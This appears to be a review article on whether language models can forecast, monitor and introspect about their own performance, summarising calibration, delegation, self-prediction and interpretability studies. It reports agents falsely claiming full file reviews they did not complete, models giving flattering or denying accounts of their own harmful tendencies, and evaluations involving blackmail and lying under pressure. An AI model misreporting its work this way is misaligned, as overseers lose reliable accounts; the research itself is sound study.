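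The two studies disagree about whether Claude models gain or lose confidence while working. They used different Claude models, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned a copy that read the agent's work in progress. Kaddour and colleagues also told the copy to consider signs of confusion, which alone may have lowered its confidence. Both studies found overconfidence before the work began, so that result is better supported than whether confidence rises or falls during the work.

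The outcome of a long search for information is even harder to predict. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several standard measures of uncertainty on agents built from five models and found that measurements taken early in a search could not predict failure. An agent that appears uncertain early on may switch to a better line of search, or it may appear confident and still reach the wrong answer.

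A less demanding test is whether an agent can report how far it has got in a task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required the agent at a simulated telecom help desk to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task, then compared the tags with the actual state of the simulation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 90% of the time before they had changed anything and at least 87% of the time once the task was complete, but less than 12% of the time in between. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, once the researchers had removed some formatting around its tags. After completion it was right only 48% of the time, and its mistakes always named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern.

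Some of these late mistakes may depend on what counts as complete. When a task properly ends with handing the customer to a human, an agent might hesitate to call it complete because the customer's problem remains unsolved. An agent that wrongly thinks it has more to do also usually causes less trouble than one that stops early.

### Errors already made

Kaddour and colleagues found that models were no better at judging a finished patch than at forecasting success, even though a reviewer has the work to examine. Copies of the model that reviewed the patch had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, while copies that had seen only the task and the existing code had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. The reviewers did worse for all three models, though the difference for any one model could easily be chance. Reviewers seem to have taken a plausible patch for a correct one. In one case, a reviewer gave an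 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a list. The patch failed, and a copy instructed to find bugs had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out.

Asking for bugs lowered the forecasts of all three models, but a lower forecast doesn't always mean that the model had found one. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by about as much for good patches as for bad ones, and relabelling its original numbers would have given better calibration. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad patches, as they should if they were detecting real errors, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

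Suvarna and colleagues got more encouraging results. They collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each terminal task, had a model score every attempt from its transcript, and picked the attempt with the highest score. On the easier benchmark, picking at random would yield a working solution 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would find one 85% of the time. The success rate was 65% with GLM-5.2 as the judge and 54% with Qwen3.5-9B judging its own attempts. Because every choice was among attempts at the same task, a sense of which tasks are hard could not have helped, so this is better evidence of error detection than a high AUROC across a mixed set of tasks.

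This setting also makes success easier to judge, because the transcripts contain error messages and test results that a bare answer lacks. That may be why these models could pick out good attempts, while the self-ratings that Cao and colleagues collected could not be used to do so. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B marked 31 of its 32 attempts at one task as successful when only one was.

A model may also fail to flag an error that it can recognise. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave models identical text and changed only the label for who had written it, which affected whether they flagged the error. However, finding an error is often harder for models than fixing it. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that models could repair an error once told where it was, but could not locate it themselves.

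Current frontier models still often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six AI companies and found that 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers above 90. In one condition, it gave 123 answers rated above 90, with an average confidence of 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Because these ratings hardly varied, they were of little use for identifying the 17% that were wrong.

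An agent can detect some of its errors without judgment because it has a record of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files. They counted a file as covered if the agent, or any helper agent it had started, saw at least one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47 of 100 runs, admitted a gap in 13, did not mention the gap in one and falsely claimed a full review in 39. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

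These agents could have found the gap by comparing the list of files with their own actions. Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about intent, and their test can't distinguish an agent that never checked from one that noticed the gap and didn't report it. Admissions are more informative, because an agent that correctly admits a gap must have picked up some sign of it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, and all nine unsupported reports claimed success.

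Performance varies by model and task. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control a robot by writing code and then state whether they had succeeded, judging from camera images and sensor readings. The final assessments of OpenAI's Astra were correct more often than those of its competitors, including when it had failed. Agents can therefore detect their own errors in some settings, especially when they can see the results of their actions, but the evidence does not support relying on this ability in general.

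### Acting on a forecast

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts by offering them work contracts. A contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed, and the model could decline. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see the results of the earlier ones.

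By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose. It had become more selective but no better at telling which tasks it could do, since its AUROC did not improve. Greater selectivity is all that control requires once a model can rank tasks decently by its chance of success. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. All the models remained at least somewhat overconfident, despite failing half the time.

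All the models chose roughly rationally given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, which made their choices worse. This test of rationality is not very demanding, because the researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same choices. They also asked for a forecast at every contract, and making a forecast may change what a model then chooses.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows from experiments on animals to test self-knowledge without asking the model for a forecast. In the Delegate Game, a model is given a hard question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. It can see how the teammate did on earlier questions. If the model has some sense of what it knows, it should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman identified those by testing each model on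 the questions beforehand.

A model could also do well by passing on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the type of answer, human ratings of difficulty where they existed, the length of the question, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the partial correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer was never above 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Whether an earlier answer was right is only a rough guide to how sure the model was, so Ackerman also used how evenly the model had spread its probability over the answer options. With this measure, the highest partial correlation rose to nearly 0.5.

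Newer models generally did better, but Ackerman called the ability limited for several reasons. Few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Surface cues often influenced decisions as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its teammate together answered more questions correctly than the better of the two would have alone, by 5 and 9 percentage points on two sets of questions.

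One objection is that the model picks its next token from a set that includes both the possible answers and the option to delegate, so it could delegate without any monitoring when no answer has a high probability. Ackerman ran a version in which models could output only the decision to answer or delegate, and they still succeeded. We cannot be certain that the controls caught every surface cue. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025.

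The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared the results with those from a version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission".

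Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. A model could also change more answers by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for signs of each, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets used for this analysis. Models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, which counts slightly against the idea that they were predicting themselves, since those answers should be the hardest to predict. The three models that passed were also not the ones that did best at delegating, so knowing how sure one is and knowing what one would say may be separate skills.

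### Withdrawing an answer and asking for help

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* tries to measure both checking and planning in the same models. It tests 20 models on 524 questions in six areas. In five of the areas, the model answers and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet on it. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 50 points. A model that withdraws all of its answers, or none of them, scores zero.

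Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39 points. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept almost every answer and scored close to zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all were right. The paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between the rankings for accuracy and for selective withdrawal, which suggests they are close to unrelated, although it describes them as largely inverted.

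A score near zero is hard to interpret. The battery treats models that keep every answer as consistent with monitoring without control, but they could equally have no useful signal to act on, or a good signal and a very high threshold for withdrawing an answer. The score depends on both the signal and the threshold, so it measures monitoring and control together. The classifications are also fragile. Each model answered each question only once, and moving the cut-offs by five percentage points reclassifies about half the models.

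In the sixth area, the model decides whether to answer directly, take a hint first, or decline. A correct direct answer earns full credit, a correct answer after a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions directly, and the paper concludes that it monitors its answers but does not regulate its behaviour. That conclusion seems too harsh, because answering directly earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit. It could have earned more only by spotting the few questions it was likely to get wrong. Across all 20 models, selective withdrawal correlated only 0.17 with how often a model answered directly, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.57.

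Acting on a warning can also make failure more likely. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) interrupted agents when a critic model predicted failure. In one set of tests, the agents succeeded 18.9% of the time without interruptions and 8.9% to 14.5% of the time with them. One agent had correctly answered "Gweilo" when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. After three interruptions it gave the term in Chinese characters, which did not count as correct.

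The harness that Cao and colleagues built around Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy, so warnings can help when the response to them suits the problem. A fresh attempt lets the agent try another way of solving the task, whereas an interruption may lead it to abandon a correct answer. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* therefore proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions using the same number of attempts for each.

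## Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model can predict its own success fairly well just from general knowledge of which tasks are hard for AI systems. Researchers test whether it also has knowledge specific to itself by comparing its statements with the predictions of an outsider that has the same information. The outsider may be another language model, a simple classifier or an average of other models' results.

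Accurate self-prediction alone isn't evidence that a model has privileged access to itself. Suppose a model's predictions of whether it will solve a maths problem are right 80% of the time. If a different model that has seen the same problems predicts the first model's results equally well, the first model's accuracy is no sign of privileged access. If the second model is right only 60% of the time, the first may have a source of information that the second lacks.

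However, such a gap can have other causes. The outsider may be a worse forecaster, which researchers can check by having each of two models predict both models' behaviour. It may also have seen less of the first model's past behaviour, so a fair test gives both the same record. It is harder to rule out that the first model is guessing how any AI system would respond and basing that guess on its own tendencies, which would make the guess fit its own behaviour best. Similarly, a person who takes sugar in their tea and assumes that everybody does will predict their own order correctly without any self-examination.

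### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known positive result is from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They asked models hypothetical questions about their own responses, such as what the second character of the output would be if the model received a certain prompt. They fine-tuned one model on the correct answers about itself, and a second model on the same facts about the first. In one pairing, the first model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while the second predicted the first model's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In another pairing, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%.

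The self-trained model might only have memorised facts about itself more readily. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour with further training. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, a shift that memorised facts about the old behaviour can't explain.

They suggest that the model may simulate itself. When asked for the second character of its answer, it may work out the answer internally and then read off the character. One of the researchers, in the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post presenting the work, agreed that answering a question and predicting the answer could well involve similar processes. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but not as second-order computation, because the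 model could produce the answer in the ordinary way.

Whether a model has privileged access to its own behavior depends on who the outsider is. A developer can give the model the original prompt and read the second character of the reply. This takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more reliable than a prediction that is right half the time, so such a self-prediction doesn't count as privileged access under the definition that Song and colleagues propose. Self-prediction would be more valuable if it could forecast something that takes a lot of computation to observe, such as the outcome of a long task.

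The models were poor at predicting properties of longer responses, and training them to predict themselves didn't help on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Self-simulation would explain the first failure, since a model can't work out a long response in the few steps before it must answer. The researcher in the online discussion also pointed out that it is easy to find tasks where models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

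A more recent study, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), found an advantage without any special training. It gave about ten models four tasks and did not let them reason in writing first. The models had to predict a particular word of their own response, predict which option they would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which of five phrasings of a question had produced a given response, and guess a secret word from clues they had written themselves. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

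Resemblance could also produce this result. A model that associates a certain clue with a certain word can use that association both to write the clue and to solve it later, without knowing anything about its own habits. Nearly all the models also scored above 90% on the clue task, which left little room for differences. More interestingly, on moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's prediction of the choice it would reach after reasoning was much closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. But an outsider might have made the same prediction, and the request to predict may just have prompted a more careful answer.

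### A comparison with near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed resemblance between models directly in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Their 21 open models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and included versions of the same OLMo-2 model that differed only in the random starting point of their training. A model with privileged access to its own preferences should describe them better than it describes those of a nearly identical model.

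They measured these preferences in two ways, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. They then calculated how closely each model's stated preferences tracked its own direct preferences and those of every other model.

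All the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance by both methods. But on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Models with similar direct preferences predicted each other better, so the statements carried some information. Still, a model's statements matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of nearly identical models. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result on encyclopedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

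Near twins may be too strict a control, because a twin with almost the same preferences leaves little for privileged access to reveal. The low correlation within a single model is harder to explain, since a model that had access to its own probabilities should report them far more accurately. The models apparently use different knowledge to write sentences than to answer questions about them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a different method of addition from the one it uses. Song and colleagues allow that larger commercial models might do better. They also suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage partly because they fine-tuned their models for self-prediction and did not control for model similarity.

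### Guessing the temperature from the text

The main example of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* is a Gemini model that wrote a short sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from it whether its temperature setting was high or low. Song and colleagues compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and correctly says they have a fever, as anyone in the room could have done.

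To see what the models were relying on, the researchers varied the style of the sentence as well as the temperature. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the subject was fictional.

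The researchers then showed each model sentences that it or another model had written, together with the original instruction, and asked it to judge the writer's temperature. The models did no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

This is a good test of the original example but a weak test of introspection in general. Temperature takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities, so no hidden state directly represents the setting. A model might still detect that its text contained words it had given low probabilities, and an outsider would not have those probabilities. The four models did not seem to use this clue.

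### What models say about how they would behave

Users and developers often want to know a model's tendencies across many situations, such as how readily it gives in when a user disputes a correct answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' descriptions of their own tendencies on nine evaluations. Two record how often an airline's AI customer-service agent breaks company rules and how often it hands the customer to a human. The others cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, knowledge of academic subjects, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail by an agent whose goals are under threat.

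Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the pushback evaluation, each situation is an academic subject, and the researchers measured the share of correct answers in that subject that a model abandoned under pushback. They had the model predict these shares and correlated its predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions rose and fell exactly in line with behaviour, and a model that gave the same prediction everywhere scored zero. Before the final scoring, the researchers used a separate set of situations to choose the prompts and fix their main claims. They tested nine models but counted twelve, because they ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning.

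Even a perfect forecast wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, because those rates contain chance errors. If a model truly fails 30% of the questions in a subject and the researchers ask 20, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could achieve, called the noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation. They excluded cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71, and cases where a model behaved identically in every situation, leaving nothing to rank.

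They then varied what the predictor knew and whom the question was about.

| Who makes the prediction | Information available | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
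| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Nobody: average measured behaviour of other models | None about this model | 0.53 |

The first figure is low partly because models deny the behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, which earns a score of zero however much the model knows. When models had to say which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. The researchers also tried a survey technique that hides any single admission by having a model say only how many items on a list apply to it. This did not help in the four evaluations where they used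 it.

Seeing the exact items helped, but the question about AI agents in general worked just as well, and the difference of 0.03 in its favour could easily be chance. The comparison with other models' answers understates self-knowledge, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors, while a single model's answer keeps all of its own. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so there was almost no sign of self-knowledge.

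The researchers found a small exception when they removed whatever the average behaviour of other models could already explain and checked whether self-predictions added anything. Predictions from a bare description added nothing detectable, but predictions from the exact items still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, mostly because of the tests of demographic bias and pushback. This might be a trace of self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that the correlation could also come from a model using information in the items that the average doesn't capture.

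Newer and larger models were no better at describing themselves, though there were too few models to rule out a modest improvement. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, self-predictions from the exact items correlated with behaviour at 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The frontier models also predicted the smaller models about as well as they predicted themselves.

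### When a null result means little

These averages combine cases that differ greatly in how much there was to know about a particular model. If all models find the same subjects hard, a model with perfect self-knowledge and one with a perfect theory of AI in general will make nearly the same predictions. In that case, a tie between the two questions is no evidence about whether the model has access to itself.

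Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of real variation that is particular to a model as

share particular to the model = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, for example, the share would be 56%. On the test of academic knowledge it was only about 4%, and on the test with points for wrong answers about 10%. Failure to find self-knowledge there is almost uninformative. On the airline tests the share was as high as 97%, so self-knowledge had plenty of room to show itself.

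The most informative tests were also the hardest to measure. Each correlation on the airline tests rests on only seven situations, and even a model that had "seen the items" had seen only how each conversation began. Self-predictions beat predictions about AI agents in general on both airline tests (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02), but other models' self-predictions did about as well as the model's own or better. A large share of behaviour on the demographic bias test was also particular to each model, and there the two kinds of prediction tied at 0.26. Five of the twelve entries had dropped out of that test because their behaviour was too noisy. The evidence against self-knowledge is therefore weaker than one would expect from nine evaluations and twelve models, although nothing in the data supports a strong form of self-knowledge.

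### The flattering bias

Models made more flattering predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they had only a description, and about 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On the test of academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves, so a general tendency to choose low numbers doesn't explain the difference. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the final results, though they had predicted beforehand that models would understate harmful behaviour.

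A listener could correct for a constant shift of 15 points, but not for blanket denial, because it removes the differences between situations. On the test of tool misuse, the models gave constant denials when asked about any named model, but graded answers when asked about AI agents in general. They evidently had some useful knowledge that they did not express when the question named a particular system. It is unclear whether they withhold this knowledge or fail to apply it, and Blandfort and Pawar say their experiments with incentives could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

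They attribute the generic answers to models learning a shared picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants, without being rewarded in training for tracking their own tendencies. They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of self-prediction in their training data, but the training also changed their behaviour, so each model partly described how it had behaved before fine-tuning.

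This helps reconcile the findings with those of Binder and colleagues. The second character of an answer can exist within the computation that produces the answer, and fine-tuning can teach a model to report it. But no single run of the network computes how often the model gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations. A model could get that figure only by learning it, looking it up or inferring it from information about similar systems.

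### Reporting naturally occurring hidden states

A hidden state is present while the model answers, so it might be easier to report than a long-run tendency. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this with a labelling task. They gave models sentences about moral and immoral acts, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own hidden states. To make the labels, they averaged the hidden states over each sentence, measured how far the result lay along a chosen direction, and divided the values into low and high. The model had to work out the rule from the examples and label a new sentence.

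One of the directions came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary, ordered from most variation to least. Llama-3.1-8B labelled new sentences better as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction, and better with earlier principal components than with later ones. An ideal observer of the hidden states would have done much better. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, and called this part a "metacognitive space".

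*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt asserts. For example, a prompt might say that New York is the capital of France and then ask for the capital. To measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" figured in the model's processing, the researchers copied its hidden states, one at a time, into a separate run where the model was completing the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about". They then counted how often each name appeared in the resulting text, with more frequent appearances meaning higher "belief dominance".

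They then sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 labelled examples without telling it what the labels meant, and asked it to label new questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B was right 42% to 48% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B was right 46% to 54% of the time. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma scored 39% to 43%, and Llama was barely above chance.

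To check that the models weren't just responding to the wording, Yalon and colleagues kept the text the same and added a hidden state that encoded the false answer. On the factual questions, Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. They presented the results as preliminary evidence that models can monitor their own beliefs.

Singh and colleagues asked whether an outsider could produce the same labels from the input. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so someone with the weights and enough computing power could always do so. The interesting question is whether an outsider can do it with little computation. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier for Ji-An and colleagues' task, using the vectors that the model assigns to words before it processes their context. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the principal-component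 labels at least as well as the model did, so the model's success gives no evidence of privileged access.

As a control for the moral direction, the researchers instead shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, which gave it an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy fell nearly to the level of always choosing the more common label. It could evidently recognise a moral theme in the examples, but could not report an arbitrary feature of its own state. This doesn't rule out all access to its internal states, since a system might be able to monitor meaningful states but not arbitrary ones.

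A classifier could predict the belief-dominance labels from even less information. Singh and colleagues gave it the vectors for just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the question or any sign that the prompt contained a false claim. The classifier did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons on factual questions.

| Label to predict | Model | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
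|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the true answer | Llama | 46% | 50% |
| Dominance of the false answer | Llama | 54% | 55% |
| Dominance of the true answer | Gemma | 48% | 57% |
| Dominance of the false answer | Gemma | 42% | 50% |

The classifier probably relied on how common the names are, since models' answers about familiar facts tend to be harder to change. The comparison shows that the two names are enough to predict the labels this well, and the models could have used them too. It doesn't show that the classifier learned more efficiently, because the classifier had many more training examples than the 30 that each model saw.

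The injected hidden state is better evidence, because the text stayed the same while the answers changed. According to Singh and colleagues, however, the model may have been estimating the label from its representation of the two names, and the injection disturbed that representation. So the injection shows that the answer depended on an internal state, as grounding requires, but it doesn't show that the model represented that state as its own. (Asking models directly about planted states avoids the problem of clues in the input, but Singh and colleagues found that models often mistake a manipulated prompt for a planted state.)

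### Changing a hidden state without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their hidden states when instructed to imitate sentences with a certain label. This too could have an ordinary explanation. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, a model can write another sentence about a kind act, and its hidden states will change accordingly. Even when the experimenters dictate the sentence, the model may have been preparing to write about a kind act, which could affect its hidden states.

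*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed these clues. In human neurofeedback, people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which pattern of brain activity controls its size. In the language-model version, the model must repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it receives a score from 0 to 100, calculated by a probe that reads sentiment, moral acceptability or truth from its hidden states. The instructions tell it to raise the score but not what the score measures.

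The design follows a strict two-part definition of privileged access. An outside observer who knows only the model's input and output must not be able to recover the quantity reliably, and the model must be able to access it because its internal states encode it. An observer of these sessions would see only the same sentence and a series of numbers.

Each session ran in three versions. One rewarded, for example, a more positive internal representation of the sentence, another rewarded a more negative one, and the third gave random scores. On the sentiment test, the representations became more positive in all three versions, so a before-and-after comparison would have made this drift look like control. The researchers therefore compared the first two versions at the final turn, using four Llama and Qwen models, five depths in the network and three datasets. They looked at both the probe's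 reading and the model's own judgment of the sentence.

The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons. That is far more than chance would produce, but the effects were small and uneven. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 and truth for eight. One model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19.

Some of these effects may not involve control. As the representations drift towards the positive, a model rewarded for positivity receives rising scores, while one rewarded for negativity receives falling scores. Reading good or bad scores might itself affect how positively the model represents the sentence. This would fit with the effects being concentrated in the sentiment test, though the study does not establish it.

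Aoki and colleagues say that success on their test would be good evidence of privileged control, but that failure wouldn't rule it out. The test is demanding because the model has to discover which internal feature matters from scores alone. It also differs from most useful self-monitoring. For example, a coding agent that detects its own doubt about a patch needs to rerun its tests, but it doesn't need to strengthen or weaken the internal signal of doubt.

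### What each use loses without privileged access

A system can often predict its own performance from a good theory of AI systems in general. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.83 with a model's performance across academic subjects. An agent using this pattern could hand over the questions AI systems usually get wrong, and would usually be right to do so.

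The general theory fails when a system is unusual. On the test of breaking airline rules, the average behaviour of other models correlated at −0.09 with a model's own behaviour, so an agent could not have used it to anticipate which requests would lead it to break them. The theory also does not help an agent notice that its current attempt is going wrong.

A generic self-report is less useful to someone who wants to know about one particular system. Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants, one that gives in to mistaken users 5% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Asked how often they give in, both answer "about 10%" because they have learned the same picture of AI assistants. Their answers may help someone who knows nothing about AI, but they give the company no reason to prefer one assistant to the other. The company could have learned as much by asking either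 of them about AI assistants in general, and that answer would probably have been less self-flattering.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up a record of its measured behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection. When direct testing is impossible, they recommend measuring a closely related model or asking about AI agents in general. But Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from models' past results than those models did themselves, so a listener who can get the record may do better to show it to another model.

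## How a stated confidence is produced inside the network

A model should find it easier to rate its confidence in an answer than to describe its long-run tendencies, because the question and the answer are both in the text it is processing. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how these ratings arise in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers.

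Two hypotheses describe when a model might work out its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes nothing about confidence until someone asks. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it forms an estimate as it processes the answer and stores it for later. The stated confidence might restate the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens, or it might come from a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

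In the main experiments, Gemma read a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to rate its confidence in the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma had to reply without writing out any reasoning. It had answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried information about correctness.

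These models can attend only to earlier text, so at the line break after the answer, the network has access to the question and answer but not to the later request for a rating. A confidence signal at the line break must therefore have formed before the request.

This design has one weakness. Gemma was reading an answer it had written earlier, introduced as such by an opening line. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a network computes the same hidden states for a text whether it reads or writes it, but this holds only if the preceding text is also the same, and here it was not. The opening line might itself have encouraged Gemma to evaluate the answer.

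### Interfering with the signal

The first experiment steered Gemma with a confidence vector, which the researchers computed by subtracting the average hidden state for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. If confidence were computed just in time, steering there should have done nothing, because there would be no confidence to change yet. Steering at the final colon also worked, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

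The researchers used activation patching to test whether the state at the line break is enough to produce a confident rating. They took answers that Gemma had rated with high confidence and replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This removed the information about what the answer was, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer. Only cached retrieval predicts that restoring the state at the line break should help. Doing so at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Restoring the state at the final colon recovered nearly all of it from about layer 30 on, but this is less informative because the network computes its reply directly from that state.

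A third experiment, called noising, tested whether the ratings depend on the hidden state at the line break. The researchers replaced that state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. If the model computed its confidence just in time, the ratings would not have changed, but the replacement partly disrupted them, most of all at layer 25. The same replacement at the colon affected the ratings after layer 30.

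All three results could also arise if the hidden state at the line break stored only the answer's content and later stages computed the confidence from it. To test this, the researchers copied that state from the run for one question into the run for another. If the state held only content, the confidence of the answer it came from should not affect the new rating. But states from low-confidence answers lowered high ratings, and states from high-confidence answers raised low ones. These changes were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, and the effect peaked at layer 26.

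### The route from the answer to the rating

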